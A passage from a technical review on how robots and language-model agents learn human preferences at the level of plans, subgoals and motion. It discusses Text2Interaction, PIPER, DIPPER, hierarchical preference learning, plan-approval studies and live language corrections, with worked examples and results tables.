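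The method also doesn't learn how much each wish matters. For example, a user may want the cupboards closed but also want the robot to operate as few of them as possible. These wishes conflict if the cupboards start out open, and the researchers assume they are equally important.

Sometimes a planner can't both satisfy the user's preferences and finish the task. *Coloring Between the Lines* (2025) compares two ways of handling this in a cooking task. A planner that dropped the personal constraints and tried again always served the meal. A planner that kept them consistently followed the user's preferences but completed the task less often. Dropping the constraints is sensible if the user likes less salt, but dangerous if an engineer has recorded a nut allergy as a preference.

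### Splitting preferences into task, motion and control

Some instructions concern more than the plan. *Text2Interaction* (Thumm, Agia and colleagues, 2024) divides preferences into those about the task (what the robot should do), motion (which path it should take) and control (how fast, softly or precisely it should move). The task level corresponds to the plan, and the other two correspond to what this reference calls motion.

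A user gives one instruction, such as asking for a screwdriver with the handle towards them. A large language model turns it into a sequence of skills, settings for the robot's controller, and short programs that score possible movements. Write $F$ for the event that the robot can carry out the plan, and $T$, $C$ and $M$ for the events that it satisfies the user's task, control and motion preferences. The probability that everything goes well is

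$$P(F)\,P(T\mid F)\,P(C\mid F,T)\,P(M\mid F,T,C).$$

This factorisation holds for any four events. Thumm and colleagues add the assumption that satisfying the task preference depends on the sequence of skills but not on the controller settings or the details of each movement. They also assume that satisfying the control preference does not depend on the details of each movement.

With the skills and controller settings fixed, a planner chooses movements to maximise

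$$\prod_t m_t\,q_t,$$

where $m_t$ is the estimated chance that the movement at step $t$ satisfies the user and $q_t$ is the chance that the robot can carry it out. Multiplying the two penalises a plan that fails badly on either. A movement with a 0.9 chance of working and a 0.1 chance of pleasing the user has the same sum as one with 0.5 for both, but its product is 0.09 instead of 0.25. If the planner finds no plan with a product above zero, the system chooses a single skill and then plans again from there.

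A real robot arm handed a screwdriver to 18 people, 16 of whom had experience in robotics. All but one preferred Text2Interaction to a system that considered only whether the plan would succeed, and 83% agreed that Text2Interaction took their preferences into account. Two-thirds preferred the handover that followed their own instruction to one that followed the researchers' instruction.

The rival system didn't account for how people wanted to receive the screwdriver, so the comparison mainly shows that they liked having the handle towards them, not that dividing preferences into levels helped. A simulated test on 15 object-rearrangement tasks is better evidence for multiplying the scores. Text2Interaction satisfied preferences much better than a version that added the scores, and its success rate was similar or higher. Both experiments concentrated on motion and control, so they provide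 little evidence about preferences over plans.

The independence assumption can fail in an ordinary house. Suppose an owner asks a robot for tea and tells it not to go anywhere that would wake the baby. The robot can carry out either of two plans, a direct one that passes the nursery or one that goes through the garden. The nursery plan satisfies the owner with probability 0.9 if the robot creeps and 0.1 if it hurries, while the garden plan satisfies them with probability 0.7 at any speed. Suppose also that the owner has no other preferences.

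A program that gives the direct plan a single score, regardless of speed, might use the average of 0.5. It would then send the robot through the garden, although going slowly past the nursery is better. If it used 0.9, it might send the robot past the nursery at high speed. Text2Interaction's language model produces the plan and the settings together, so it could avoid both mistakes by choosing a slow setting with the direct plan. But when the system chooses one skill at a time, it scores how well each skill fits the instruction without considering speed.

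### When people cannot follow the plan they prefer

A robot could also learn about plans by watching what people do, but people often do what they can instead of what they would like. *Learning User Plan Preferences Obfuscated by Feasibility Constraints* (Li, Cushing and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a poor graduate student who prefers to fly but usually travels by car.

Suppose a traveller who prefers trains makes 100 trips, and there is a station nearby for only ten of them.

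| | Trips | By train | By bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Station nearby | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| No station nearby | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| All trips | 100 | 8 | 92 |

When both trains and buses were possible, the traveller chose trains by four to one. Across all trips, though, they took buses by more than eleven to one, so a program that counts trips will infer that they prefer buses. The count correctly predicts what the traveller will do next week, but it would be a bad guide for an assistant booking a trip from a city with a good station.

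Li and colleagues correct for this by recording which plans were possible on each occasion. Li, Cushing and colleagues (2010), in *Learning Probabilistic Hierarchical Task Networks to Capture User Preferences*, set out the reasoning. Let $P(\phi)$ be the share of occasions on which the person would choose plan $\phi$ if every plan were possible. When only the plans in a set $S$ are possible, the person chooses $\phi$ with probability

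$$P(\phi \mid S) = \frac{P(\phi)}{\sum_{\phi' \in S} P(\phi')}.$$

The denominator is the same for every plan in the set, so the ratio of two plans' choice probabilities doesn't depend on which other plans are available. For a choice between two plans, the formula is Bradley-Terry with $\log P(\phi)$ in place of the summed rewards.

The program can therefore combine choices from different situations. If someone chooses planes over trains three to one, and trains over bicycles five to one, they should choose planes over bicycles fifteen to one, even if nobody has seen them make that choice. With all three available, they would fly 71% of the time, take the train 24% and cycle 5%. If no chain of choices links two plans, the program can report that the person's preference between them is unknown.

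Li and colleagues tested this on simulated users whose least preferred plans were the ones most often possible. For each pair of plans, a program scored 1 if it agreed with the user, −1 if it disagreed and 0 if it declined to answer. On randomly generated preferences, counting alone did slightly worse than guessing, while the corrected method recovered nearly all the preferences when it had enough data. On a task of moving packages by plane or truck, counting scored 0.34, which means it agreed with the user on 67% of pairs, and the corrected method scored 0.85. The gap was smaller on a mining task, where counting scored 0.61 and the corrected method 0.71.

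The correction assumes that what people want doesn't depend on what they can have. Li and colleagues mention the fox in Aesop's fable, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. A traveller with no station nearby may come to like the bus in the same way. The program also needs data on which alternatives the person was aware of, because a traveller who hasn't heard about a new station isn't rejecting the train. Their method can't generally express preferences that depend on circumstances, such as preferring trains to planes only in Europe.

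Asking people to compare two plans removes part of the problem, because the engineer chooses which plans they see. But people may still prefer a plan that takes the bus over one that takes the train if they doubt that the train is available.

### Subgoals marked by a person

*Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pan and Shen, 2018) uses subgoals to reduce the number of demonstrations a person has to give. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations of a task. Here, a person gives one or two complete demonstrations and marks the states that every successful path has to cross, such as the doorway between two rooms. The agent then tries to get from each marked state to the next. If it takes more than a set number of steps beyond the minimum, the person demonstrates that part again. The agent learns from its own failures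 as well as from the demonstrations.

They tested the method on simulated mazes and a simulated parking task with about 5,000 states. In the parking task, the agent needed fewer demonstrations than the other methods to do nearly as well as possible. Randomly chosen subgoals worked in the smallest maze, a 12-by-12 grid, but not in a 16-by-16 one, so it matters which states people mark. People chose the subgoals, but a shortest-path program produced the demonstrations, so the experiments don't measure how much effort the method saves a human teacher.

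Although a person supplies these subgoals, they aren't preferences. If $\xi_1, \ldots, \xi_n$ are all the successful paths, the subgoals are the states that the paths share:

$$S_{\text{sub}} = \xi_1 \cap \xi_2 \cap \cdots \cap \xi_n.$$

If every successful path passes through a state, passing through it can't be a reason to prefer one of those paths to another. The owner's wish that the robot check the table first is a preference because the robot can deliver the tea without checking. An engineer who asks people to mark subgoals should therefore find out whether they are marking steps the task requires or steps they would like the robot to take.

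Pan and Shen argue that subgoals should earn more reward than the states around them. The extra reward helps an agent find a subgoal such as a doorway, but an agent that can collect it repeatedly might stay there, as the tea-making robot stayed with its boiling kettle.

### Approving a plan before it runs

Language-model agents can write a plan before they act, so people can approve or change it first. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) studied whether this helps by having 248 people use an agent for six everyday tasks in a simulated environment. Some participants could edit the agent's plan and others had to accept it. In each group, some could check and correct each action, while the others let the agent carry out the plan by itself. Participants earned a small bonus for every good plan and every correct result.

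The researchers chose three tasks where the agent's plan was flawed and three where it was good. They rated each plan from 1 to 5 against the task's requirements. The table gives the average rating before and after editing and the share of tasks that ended with the correct result. A rating appears as a range where the two groups of editors differed.

| Task | Original plan | Edited plan | Correct with no involvement | Plan editing only | Action checking only | Both |
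|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Television repair | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Alarm | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Flight | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.7–4.6 | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |

Editing improved the plan for exchanging currency but made all three good plans worse. For the alarm, editing also led to significantly more wrong results. Checking actions made a significant difference only for the trip. Taking part in either stage increased people's workload and lowered their confidence.

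The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models, so its error rates are out of date. The ways its plans misled people are more instructive. In the currency task, the user wanted two transactions, and the agent's plan put both in one step. The plan looked complete, but the agent carried out only one action per step, so it left out one transaction. Most participants didn't fix the plan, even though they had learned about this rule in a tutorial.

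The plan for the trip was correct, but it failed because, at the selection step, the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Even a careful reading of the plan would not have revealed this. Across all the tasks, about a third of the top-rated plans still produced a wrong result, nearly always because the agent filled in a detail wrongly or failed to produce a usable action.

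He and colleagues also asked participants whether they trusted each plan to lead to a correct result. On average, people who couldn't edit the plans trusted 87% of the flawed ones and 87% of the good ones, so their trust didn't indicate whether a plan was good. People who could edit the plans were no better at judging them.

These results concern errors more than preferences. The researchers gave everyone the same tasks and rated plans against their own standard, so participants who deleted a step they wouldn't have wanted in real life could only lower the rating. One participant complained that the plans were far too detailed and doubted that people needed to see them as long as the job got done. That is a preference about the outcome, which plan approval would be a poor way to learn.

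### Plans, actions and attention

The usual alternative is to ask the user to approve individual actions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes approval fatigue, in which people who face many such requests stop paying close attention to them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that this kind of oversight is already under strain, and lists reviewing plans in advance among the alternatives. But a user who reviews a plan in advance still has to remember the plan and keep track of what the agent has done so far.

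The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) differed in when and how they oversaw agents. How closely they watched depended on the task and the situation, and some reviewed complex tasks more carefully. One said following an agent too closely defeats the purpose of using it. Developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) started their oversight earlier. They set limits before giving the agent a task and worked out a plan with it before it began.

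As people gain experience with an agent, they also pay less attention to single actions. Anthropic studied how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users give it more freedom. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users interrupt more often when something looks unusual. They seem to wait for signs of trouble instead of checking every action.

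That works only if people can see that something is wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect. They readily found defects that made an automatic check fail, but when the checks passed, they often missed the defect and remained confident. In earlier interviews with 12 other people, one said that users don't care what commands an agent gives as long as it achieves the end goal. Someone approving a plan has less evidence than the people doing the programming tasks, who had finished code they could run and test.

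Checking partway through a task, when the user can see what a step has done, may be a better compromise. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming an agent's work at intermediate points reduced completion time by 13.54% compared with confirming only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it.

### Is plan approval the most informative feedback?

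There is a good case for asking users about plans, because one answer covers many actions, the steps are in words people understand, and the user can object before anything goes wrong. The case is much stronger for editing a plan than for approving it, because an edit can convey more information. Someone who arranges six subgoals chooses one of 720 possible orders, which conveys up to 9.5 bits. A yes or no conveys at most one bit, and only about half a bit if the user says yes 87% of the time.

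Feedback on a plan is good evidence of which subgoals, ordering and constraints people want, but weak evidence that the plan will work. Without knowing any robotics, a robot's owner knows better than anyone whether they want it to knock first. But they are guessing when they judge whether it will manage to open the door.

Even a plan that the agent follows exactly can have effects that the owner didn't expect. Suppose the owner approves a plan to carry the tea past the window, unaware that the dog is asleep there. If a program treats the approval as a full statement of the owner's preferences, it will conclude that they don't mind the robot climbing over the dog, even though they would have objected at once to a video of it. The same problem arises when judges with false beliefs compare clips, but a list of subgoals gives the owner even less chance to notice the mistake.

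The wording of a plan can also hide choices. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a system in which the user and the agent edit a shared plan, written in ordinary language so that the user can check it easily. Within each step, the agent can take several actions and change its approach if something goes wrong, so approving the plan leaves many of the agent's decisions open. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports on a study of the same system with 12 people, some of whom changed the plan only after seeing the agent's first final answer.

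A participant in He and colleagues' study suggested working this way, by planning, testing, observing and then returning to the plan. He and colleagues propose that the agent first run the plan in simulation, so that people can see the result before deciding whether to change anything. In the tea example, the robot would show its owner a simulated trip along with the list of subgoals. If the simulation included the dog, the owner could then object to the route past the window.

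## Learning preferences at several levels at once

An owner watching a simulated robot deliver tea may object to its route past the dog or to the way it swings the cup as it turns a corner. If the robot has a hierarchical policy, the upper level chooses the route and the lower level moves the arm, so each complaint requires a change to a different level. Several methods train such agents from preferences or corrections. In the experiments, however, most of the preferences came from programs rather than people, so we can learn more from the results about how to train these agents than about what people want from them.

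### Comparing sequences of subgoals

Suppose the upper level picks a new subgoal every $k$ steps. If it picks $g_0$ in state $s_0$, then $g_k$ in state $s_k$ and so on, its part of the run is

$$\sigma = \big((s_0,g_0),\,(s_k,g_k),\,\ldots,\,(s_{(n-1)k},g_{(n-1)k})\big).$$

A program can learn from comparisons of these sequences by using the Bradley-Terry formula with subgoals in place of movements:

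$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \hat r(s^1_{ik}, g^1_{ik})}{\exp \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \hat r(s^1_{ik}, g^1_{ik}) + \exp \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \hat r(s^2_{ik}, g^2_{ik})}.$$

SkiP adds up rewards for skills in the same way. Suppose both runs start with the subgoal of grasping the cup, which earns 1. The first run then heads for the table through the hall, which earns 0.5, and the second goes past the window, which earns −0.5. The sums are 1.5 and 0.5, so the formula gives the first run a 0.73 chance of being preferred. The arm's movement between subgoals affects the sums only by changing the state in which the upper level makes its next choice.

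The lower level usually gets its own reward for reaching the subgoal the upper level sets. A program can check whether it got there, so nobody has to judge the movements. But that reward alone does not encourage the lower level to keep the cup upright on the way. An owner who cares about that needs a separate score for motion, as in Text2Interaction, or a separate model of movements, like the one Pinsler and colleagues used.

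### A changing lower level and unreachable subgoals

Both levels usually learn at the same time, so the same subgoal can lead to different results at different stages of training, a problem researchers call non-stationarity. Suppose the lower level gets through a narrow doorway 10% of the time at first and 90% of the time later. If half of the stored attempts come from each stage, their overall success rate is 50%. An upper level that learns from these attempts will choose a corridor that works 60% of the time, even though the doorway is now the better choice.

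The upper level may also choose subgoals that the lower level can't reach. If the subgoal is to get the gripper to the far side of a wall within 15 steps, the lower level will fail whatever it does and learn little from failing.

Preferences could help with the first problem. If a person ranks sequences of subgoals by how good they are as plans, the ranking stays valid as the lower level improves. But ranking plans this way may make the second problem worse, because a person who reads only the subgoals may favour a bold plan that the robot can't carry out.

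### PIPER: preferences from a goal signal

Singh, Suttle and colleagues (2024), in *PIPER*, address both problems. Their subgoals are positions, such as a point for the gripper to reach, and not named steps. In one task, a simulated arm has 225 steps to move through a maze and gets a new subgoal every 15 steps, so the upper level makes only 15 choices. Training works as follows:

1. The robot acts, and the program stores the experience of both levels separately. The lower level loses a point for each step on which it isn't close to its subgoal.
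2. The program takes two upper-level sequences from storage and gives each a score. A sequence loses a point for every subgoal after which the robot is not at the final goal.
3. Most sequences never reach the goal, so most pairs would tie. The program therefore picks a place that the robot did reach in one of the two runs, treats it as the goal, and scores both sequences again. This is called hindsight relabelling.
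4. The program adds a term for feasibility to each score, and the sequence with the higher total counts as preferred.
5. It fits a reward function for the upper level to these preferences, using the Bradley-Terry formula.
6. It replaces the rewards in the upper level's stored experience with the learned ones, and trains both levels.

Suppose two kitchen runs have five subgoals each and neither reaches the table, so both score −5. In the first run, however, the robot was at the sideboard after its third subgoal. With the sideboard as the pretend goal, the first run scores −4 and the second still scores −5, so the first ranks higher.

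The feasibility term uses the lower level's state value, which is the reward it expects when it pursues subgoal $g$ from state $s$. The score for each choice of subgoal becomes

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{goal}} + \alpha V^L(s,g).$$

The weight $\alpha$ is tiny. For picking up and moving a block, Singh and colleagues set it to 0.0001 and gave the lower level seven steps per subgoal. If the lower level loses a point on every step, the feasibility term comes to −0.0007, compared with −1 for missing the goal. Feasibility therefore matters mostly when the goal signal is tied. It can then decide the comparison, because the program records a clear winner however small the margin.

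No person makes the comparisons in PIPER. Singh and colleagues consider it impractical to collect enough human answers, so they use the goal signal instead. The learned reward can spread this signal over earlier choices, which helps training, but it can't add information about what people want. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this limitation with the example of someone who prefers a route on which the robot doesn't hit the walls.

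Using the goal signal also removes part of the expected advantage of preferences. The signal scores the states that the lower level reached, so a good sequence of subgoals can lose a comparison because the lower level couldn't yet carry it out well. Replacing the stored rewards also leaves the stored result of each subgoal unchanged, and that result may come from an outdated lower level. PIPER therefore reduces the problem of a changing lower level but doesn't remove it.

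PIPER nevertheless worked well on five simulated tasks: navigating a maze, picking up a block, pushing a block, fitting a hollow block over a post, and opening a microwave. Its success rate was above 50% on difficult tasks where most other methods made little progress. For every task except the maze, the lower level in both PIPER and the comparison methods also learned from one human demonstration. A method with ready-made skills beat PIPER in the maze but made no progress on the harder tasks.

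Removing the feasibility term made results much worse on picking up and pushing blocks, but only slightly worse on the other three tasks. Hindsight relabelling also helped most with picking up and pushing. If the weight on feasibility was too high, the upper level ended up with poor solutions.

Singh and colleagues tried real human preferences in one comparison, with an ordinary agent that had no upper level. The agent did badly on every task. This shows how hard the tasks are for such an agent, but not whether a two-level agent could learn from people's comparisons of subgoals.

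### DIPPER: training the upper level directly

A successor called DIPPER, which Singh, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) present in *Direct Preference Optimization for Primitive-Enabled Hierarchical RL*, does without the learned reward function. It uses direct preference optimisation, which changes a policy so that preferred behaviour becomes more probable. Write $\pi^H(g\mid s)$ for the probability that the upper level chooses subgoal $g$ in state $s$. The program gives each sequence the score

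$$R(\sigma) = \sum_t \left[\beta \log \pi^H(g_t\mid s_t) + \lambda\big(V^L_*(s_t,g_t) - V^L(s_t,g_t)\big)\right]$$

and minimises $\log\!\left(1+e^{R(\sigma^2)-R(\sigma^1)}\right)$ when $\sigma^1$ is the preferred sequence. The numbers $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are weights. $V^L$ is how well the lower level does at a subgoal now, and $V^L_*$ is how well the best possible lower level would do. In practice, the program estimates $V^L_*$ by giving the value function a few extra rounds of training.

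The gap between the two values makes the upper level less likely to choose subgoals that the lower level hasn't mastered. Suppose two subgoals are equally useful, but the lower level falls 1 further short of its best on the second. If $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are equal, the upper level should choose the second 37% as often as the first.

Under this definition of feasibility, the term discourages subgoals that are too hard for the lower level now, but not impossible ones. Even the best lower level can't get through a solid wall, so for a subgoal beyond the wall both values are equally low and the gap is zero. The upper level has to learn from the preferences to avoid impossible subgoals.

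On four simulated tasks, DIPPER improved on the other methods by up to 40%, although three of them did better in the maze. It beat PIPER on every task, but the comparison used a version of PIPER without hindsight relabelling. Singh and colleagues also measured the distance between the subgoals that the upper level set and the positions the robot reached, which was consistently small with DIPPER. A small distance can also mean that the upper level is setting subgoals that require only trivial movements. That happened when the researchers made $\lambda$ too large, and the robot then never reached the final goal.

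The preferences again came from the goal signal, with no human judges. Singh and colleagues describe them as stationary, arguing that the labels don't depend on how the lower level behaves. But the labels do depend on the states the robot reached, which the lower level helped determine, so a label can reflect a failure that the current lower level wouldn't repeat.

### Runs, groups of steps and single steps

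Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Solving the Granularity Mismatch*, train language-model agents on comparisons between stretches of behaviour of three lengths. Comparisons of single steps are more specific than comparisons of whole runs, but noisier. A single step also often has value only as part of a sequence, such as walking to a fridge, opening it and taking out an apple.

The method, Hierarchical Preference Learning, adds groups of steps between these two extremes. GPT-4o, a much stronger model than the ones being trained, first supplies successful runs for a smaller model to copy. The program then creates three sets of comparisons:

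- For whole runs, it pairs an expert run with a worse run by the smaller model.
- For single steps, it lets the smaller model take over at some point in the expert's run, then pairs what the model does from there with what the expert did.
- For groups, it divides the expert's run into stretches such as finding an object or using an appliance. It pairs each stretch with one of the same length by the smaller model, from the same starting point.

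The training loss is the sum of four parts:

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{copy}} + \mathcal L_{\text{run}} + \mathcal L_{\text{group}} + \mathcal L_{\text{step}}.$$

The first part rewards copying the expert. The other three use direct preference optimisation, and for a preferred stretch $u$ and a rejected stretch $v$ the loss is

$$\log\!\left(1+\exp\!\left[-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(u)} - \log\frac{\pi(v)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v)}\right)\right]\right),$$

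where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage of training. At the start the loss is 0.69. If training makes $u$ twice as likely and $v$ half as likely, and $\beta$ is 0.3, the loss falls to 0.51.

The program also estimates how good each group is by having the smaller model, as it was after copying the expert, continue several times from the end of the group. In one example, the agent has to put a clean apple in the fridge, and the group consists of washing the apple. The model finishes the task in two of three attempts, so the group scores 0.67. In the failed attempt it did not open the fridge, which had nothing to do with the washing. Comparing two groups cancels some of this error, since the same model continues from both.

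These scores determine the order of training, or curriculum. The program sorts pairs of groups into a three-by-three grid by length and by the difference in score. Training starts with short pairs that have an obvious winner, adds pairs that are somewhat longer or closer in score, and finally uses all of them. The sorting is rough because Gao and colleagues used five attempts per group. If the true success rate is 0.67, each score has a standard error of 0.21. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 0.3, which is as wide as the bands that separate easy pairs from hard ones.

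The table gives results for the larger of two small models, averaged over three training runs. The household tasks take place in a text simulation with rooms the agent hasn't seen. The last column averages six measures, including the three shown.

| Training | Household tasks | Online shopping | Database queries | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the expert | 73.6% | 31.8% | 65.2% | 60.9 |
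| Whole-run comparisons | 77.9% | 33.2% | 67.0% | 63.5 |
| Single-step comparisons | 78.1% | 33.7% | 67.2% | 63.8 |
| All three, runs cut into equal thirds | 78.9% | 34.3% | 68.0% | 65.2 |
| All three, cut where the model was uncertain | 83.3% | 35.3% | 67.8% | 66.9 |
| All three, cut by GPT-4o | 84.1% | 35.2% | 68.5% | 67.3 |

Most of the gain is on the household tasks. The last two rows are too close to show that GPT-4o's divisions are better than cutting where the model was uncertain. With the smaller model, cutting into equal thirds came second. The evidence that groups help is therefore stronger than the evidence that the cuts have to fall where a person would put them.

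In a separate set of runs, the larger model averaged 67.8 with the full curriculum, 66.9 with ordering only by difficulty, 66.7 with ordering only by length, and 65.3 with all the pairs mixed together from the start. When Gao and colleagues removed one type of comparison at a time, performance fell most when they removed the groups. Groups also needed fewer calls to the model than single steps, about 221,000 compared with 750,000 for the household tasks.

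They also prove that groups of a suitable length reduce noise while adding little bias. The proof has little bearing on these experiments because, with a discount factor of 0.99 and the settings for the household tasks, the suitable length is more than 400 steps, and the tasks last at most 30.

None of this feedback came from people. All three kinds of comparison express the same preference, for finishing the task, and differ only in how much of a run they cover. The method combines levels of granularity but not levels of description, so it would learn nothing from an owner who was happy with the result but disliked the order of the steps.

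### Which level caused the dislike?

When a person does the judging, the program has to work out which level their verdict is about. Suppose that a robot's plan has a fault in 20% of runs and its execution has a fault in 50%, that the two are independent, and that the owner dislikes a run whenever either has a fault. Out of 100 runs, we'd expect the following:

| | Faulty plan | Good plan |
|---|---|---|
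| Faulty execution | 10 | 40 |
| Good execution | 10 | 40 |

The owner dislikes 60 of the 100 runs. The plan was faulty in 20 of them and the execution in 50, so

$$P(\text{plan fault}\mid\text{dislike}) = \frac{0.2}{1-0.8\times0.5} = \frac13, \qquad P(\text{execution fault}\mid\text{dislike}) = \frac{0.5}{0.6} = \frac56.$$

These add up to more than 1 because ten of the runs have both faults. A program that attributed every disliked run to the plan would be wrong two times out of three.

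With enough data, the program could still learn to avoid faulty plans, since the owner always dislikes them and dislikes good plans only half the time. But this depends on execution faults being equally common under every plan. If one good plan needs a difficult movement that fails 80% of the time, and another needs an easy one that fails 20% of the time, the program will wrongly infer that the owner prefers the second plan. Favouring that plan will make the robot more reliable today, but the inferred preference will be a poor guide once the robot has mastered the difficult movement.

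The likely cause of a dislike also changes during training. If practice reduces execution faults from 50% to 10% of runs, the owner will dislike 28 runs in 100. Given a dislike, the probability of a plan fault rises from 0.33 to 0.71, and the probability of an execution fault falls from 0.83 to 0.36. A program that still used the old probabilities would keep correcting the arm when the plan was the more likely problem.

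It can help to ask the owner one more question: "Would you have disliked this plan even if the robot had carried it out well?" The table shows what the program should conclude after a dislike if the owner's answer is always right, and if it is right nine times in ten.

| Answer | Probability of a plan fault | Probability of an execution fault |
|---|---|---|
| No question asked | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Yes, always right | 1.00 | 0.50 |
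| No, always right | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Yes, right nine times in ten | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| No, right nine times in ten | 0.05 | 0.97 |

A "yes" makes an execution fault less likely because the faulty plan already explains the dislike. The execution could still be faulty too, so an engineer who wanted to know about both levels would need to ask about both.

Instead of asking the question, the robot could repeat the plan and see whether the owner likes the new run better. A single run that the owner likes would rule out a plan fault. If execution faults are independent from run to run, four dislikes in a row raise the probability of a plan fault to 0.80, about as much as one dislike and one fairly reliable "yes".

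People may not know which level is at fault, however. If the upper level sets a subgoal of grasping a cup from an impossible angle, the owner sees a clumsy arm and will probably blame the execution, even though the lower level may have done as well as it could. The fault lies in the combination of a subgoal and a lower level that can't reach it, so the faults at the two levels aren't independent. The feasibility terms in PIPER and DIPPER address part of this problem by using information about the robot that the owner doesn't have.

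### Corrections in words

An engineer can let people tell the robot what to do differently instead of asking who was at fault. Two methods from 2024 do this with real people and robots.

The robot in Shi, Hu and colleagues' *Yell At Your Robot* (2024) has an upper level that gives an instruction in words about every four seconds, and a lower level that carries it out. A person can say "stop" and then give the lower level a different instruction directly, such as to move a little to the left. The program saves this instruction with the camera images from around that moment, and later retrains only the upper level, so that it gives the same instruction in similar situations.

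The correction therefore trains the upper level even when the lower level made the mistake. If the gripper keeps missing a pen, the upper level learns to follow a miss with an instruction to move left, but the arm doesn't become more accurate.

Shi and colleagues tested this on a two-armed robot that packed a bag, prepared trail mix and cleaned a plate, with 20 trials for each evaluation. Live corrections raised success at the stages of packing by 25 to 50 percentage points. After retraining, the robot worked without help and was still 20 to 45 points better than at the start. The gains were smaller on the other two tasks, at 15 to 20 points for the trail mix and 15 to 25 for the plate. The people who gave the corrections had no background in computer science or robotics research, but they had operated the robot to collect its training data, so they knew it better than a new owner would.

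A request for more sweets in the trail mix concerns the outcome, and a request to lower the sponge concerns motion. The program learns from both in the same way, by learning what to say in a given situation. It can act on a correction without recording what kind of preference prompted it.

*RT-H* (Belkhale, Ding and colleagues, 2024) uses a finer division. Its model first names the next movement in a phrase such as "move arm forward", then turns the phrase into an action. Both stages count as motion in this report, so an upper level doesn't always correspond to a plan. The researchers generated the training phrases automatically from the robot's record of its movements, because people who labelled recordings were inconsistent and sometimes misjudged the direction from the camera's angle.

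During a task, a person can correct the robot by typing a different phrase to describe the movement. The program then retrains only the stage that names the movement, since the robot can already carry out the phrase. Belkhale and colleagues collected 30 successful corrected runs for each of eight kitchen tasks. For comparison, they had people correct an earlier model, which lacked the naming stage, by steering the arm. Training on those corrections reduced that model's average success rate from 25% to 13%. The robot trained on phrases improved, and its final success rate was about 50 percentage points higher than the earlier model's.

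The model with the naming stage already did about 15 points better before any corrections, which accounts for part of that lead. The researchers also suspect that steering produced movements too unlike the original training data, and that there were too few examples to learn from. They tried training the second stage on the corrected runs as well, but this sometimes made the robot worse because its actions during a correction weren't always good.

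Live corrections can also show which level limits a robot's performance, because the person takes over the upper level's job. With a person naming the movements, the robot in *RT-H* succeeded nearly every time, so its main weakness was choosing the phrase. Shi and colleagues' robot still failed fairly often with a person giving instructions, and they conclude that further progress must come from the lower level. The test is imperfect because a person who says "move left" after a miss is making up for bad execution. But it does show how much a better upper level could fix, which is more useful to an engineer than knowing which level was at fault.

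### Plans that the robot may not follow

The attribution problem assumes that the lower level at least tries to carry out the plan. Many recent hierarchical robots use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into movements. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) points out that the lower level can usually see the images and the original instruction as well as the plan, so ordinary training doesn't force it to use the plan. A robot could take the tea through the hall because the plan specified that route, or because most of the robots in its training data went that way. An owner who approves of the route may therefore be approving of a choice the plan didn't influence.

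Wulff, Tavella and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment*, use preferences to align the two levels. They first train a scoring model on recordings of a robot pushing blocks, captioned by people, to judge whether a description matches a movement. The robot then produces several pairs of descriptions and movements. The program treats the best match as preferred and the worst as rejected, and uses these preferences to retrain only the upper level.

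The results don't show much benefit. The robot's movements were about as close to the recorded ones as before. Its descriptions shared fewer words with the human captions (the word-overlap score fell from 0.41 to 0.30), although a measure of similarity in meaning hardly changed. People wrote the captions, but the scoring model made the comparisons. A low score also doesn't show whether the description or the movement was wrong, so the attribution problem remains in another form.

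Another approach is to give each subgoal its own reward. In Shoaeinaeini and Harrison's *Skill-Latent Rewards* (2026), a language model divides a task into subgoals and writes a reward formula that depends on the current one. A second model identifies the current subgoal from the screen image. A third program predicts the total reward for the run, and the agent's reward for each step is the change in this prediction. If picking up a key raises the prediction from 0.2 to 0.5, the agent receives a reward of 0.3. If the prediction then falls back to 0.2, it receives a reward of -0.3.

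In small grid worlds, the agent learned faster than agents rewarded only at the end. When it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, three subgoals worked better than five. No person gave feedback, so the language model's definition of progress replaced human preferences.

People can also say what they want from each level before the robot starts. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) derives two kinds of reward from natural-language specifications, one for the upper level's choice of skill and one for how the lower level carries it out. The upper level can consider the previous skill when choosing the next, so its reward can express some preferences about order, such as knocking immediately before entering a room. Each skill can have its own reward for execution. The owner with a sleeping baby could ask the robot to creep past the nursery and let it move at normal speed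 everywhere else.

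## Inferring the intent behind a piece of feedback

Suppose the kitchen robot is carrying a china cup high above the table, and its owner pushes its arm down. The owner may think the robot intends to reach the top shelf, when it is only lifting the cup over a vase. This mistake about the robot's intent distorts the feedback, as other mistaken beliefs do. The owner also has a purpose in pushing, and even an owner who guesses the robot's intent correctly may push for any of several reasons.

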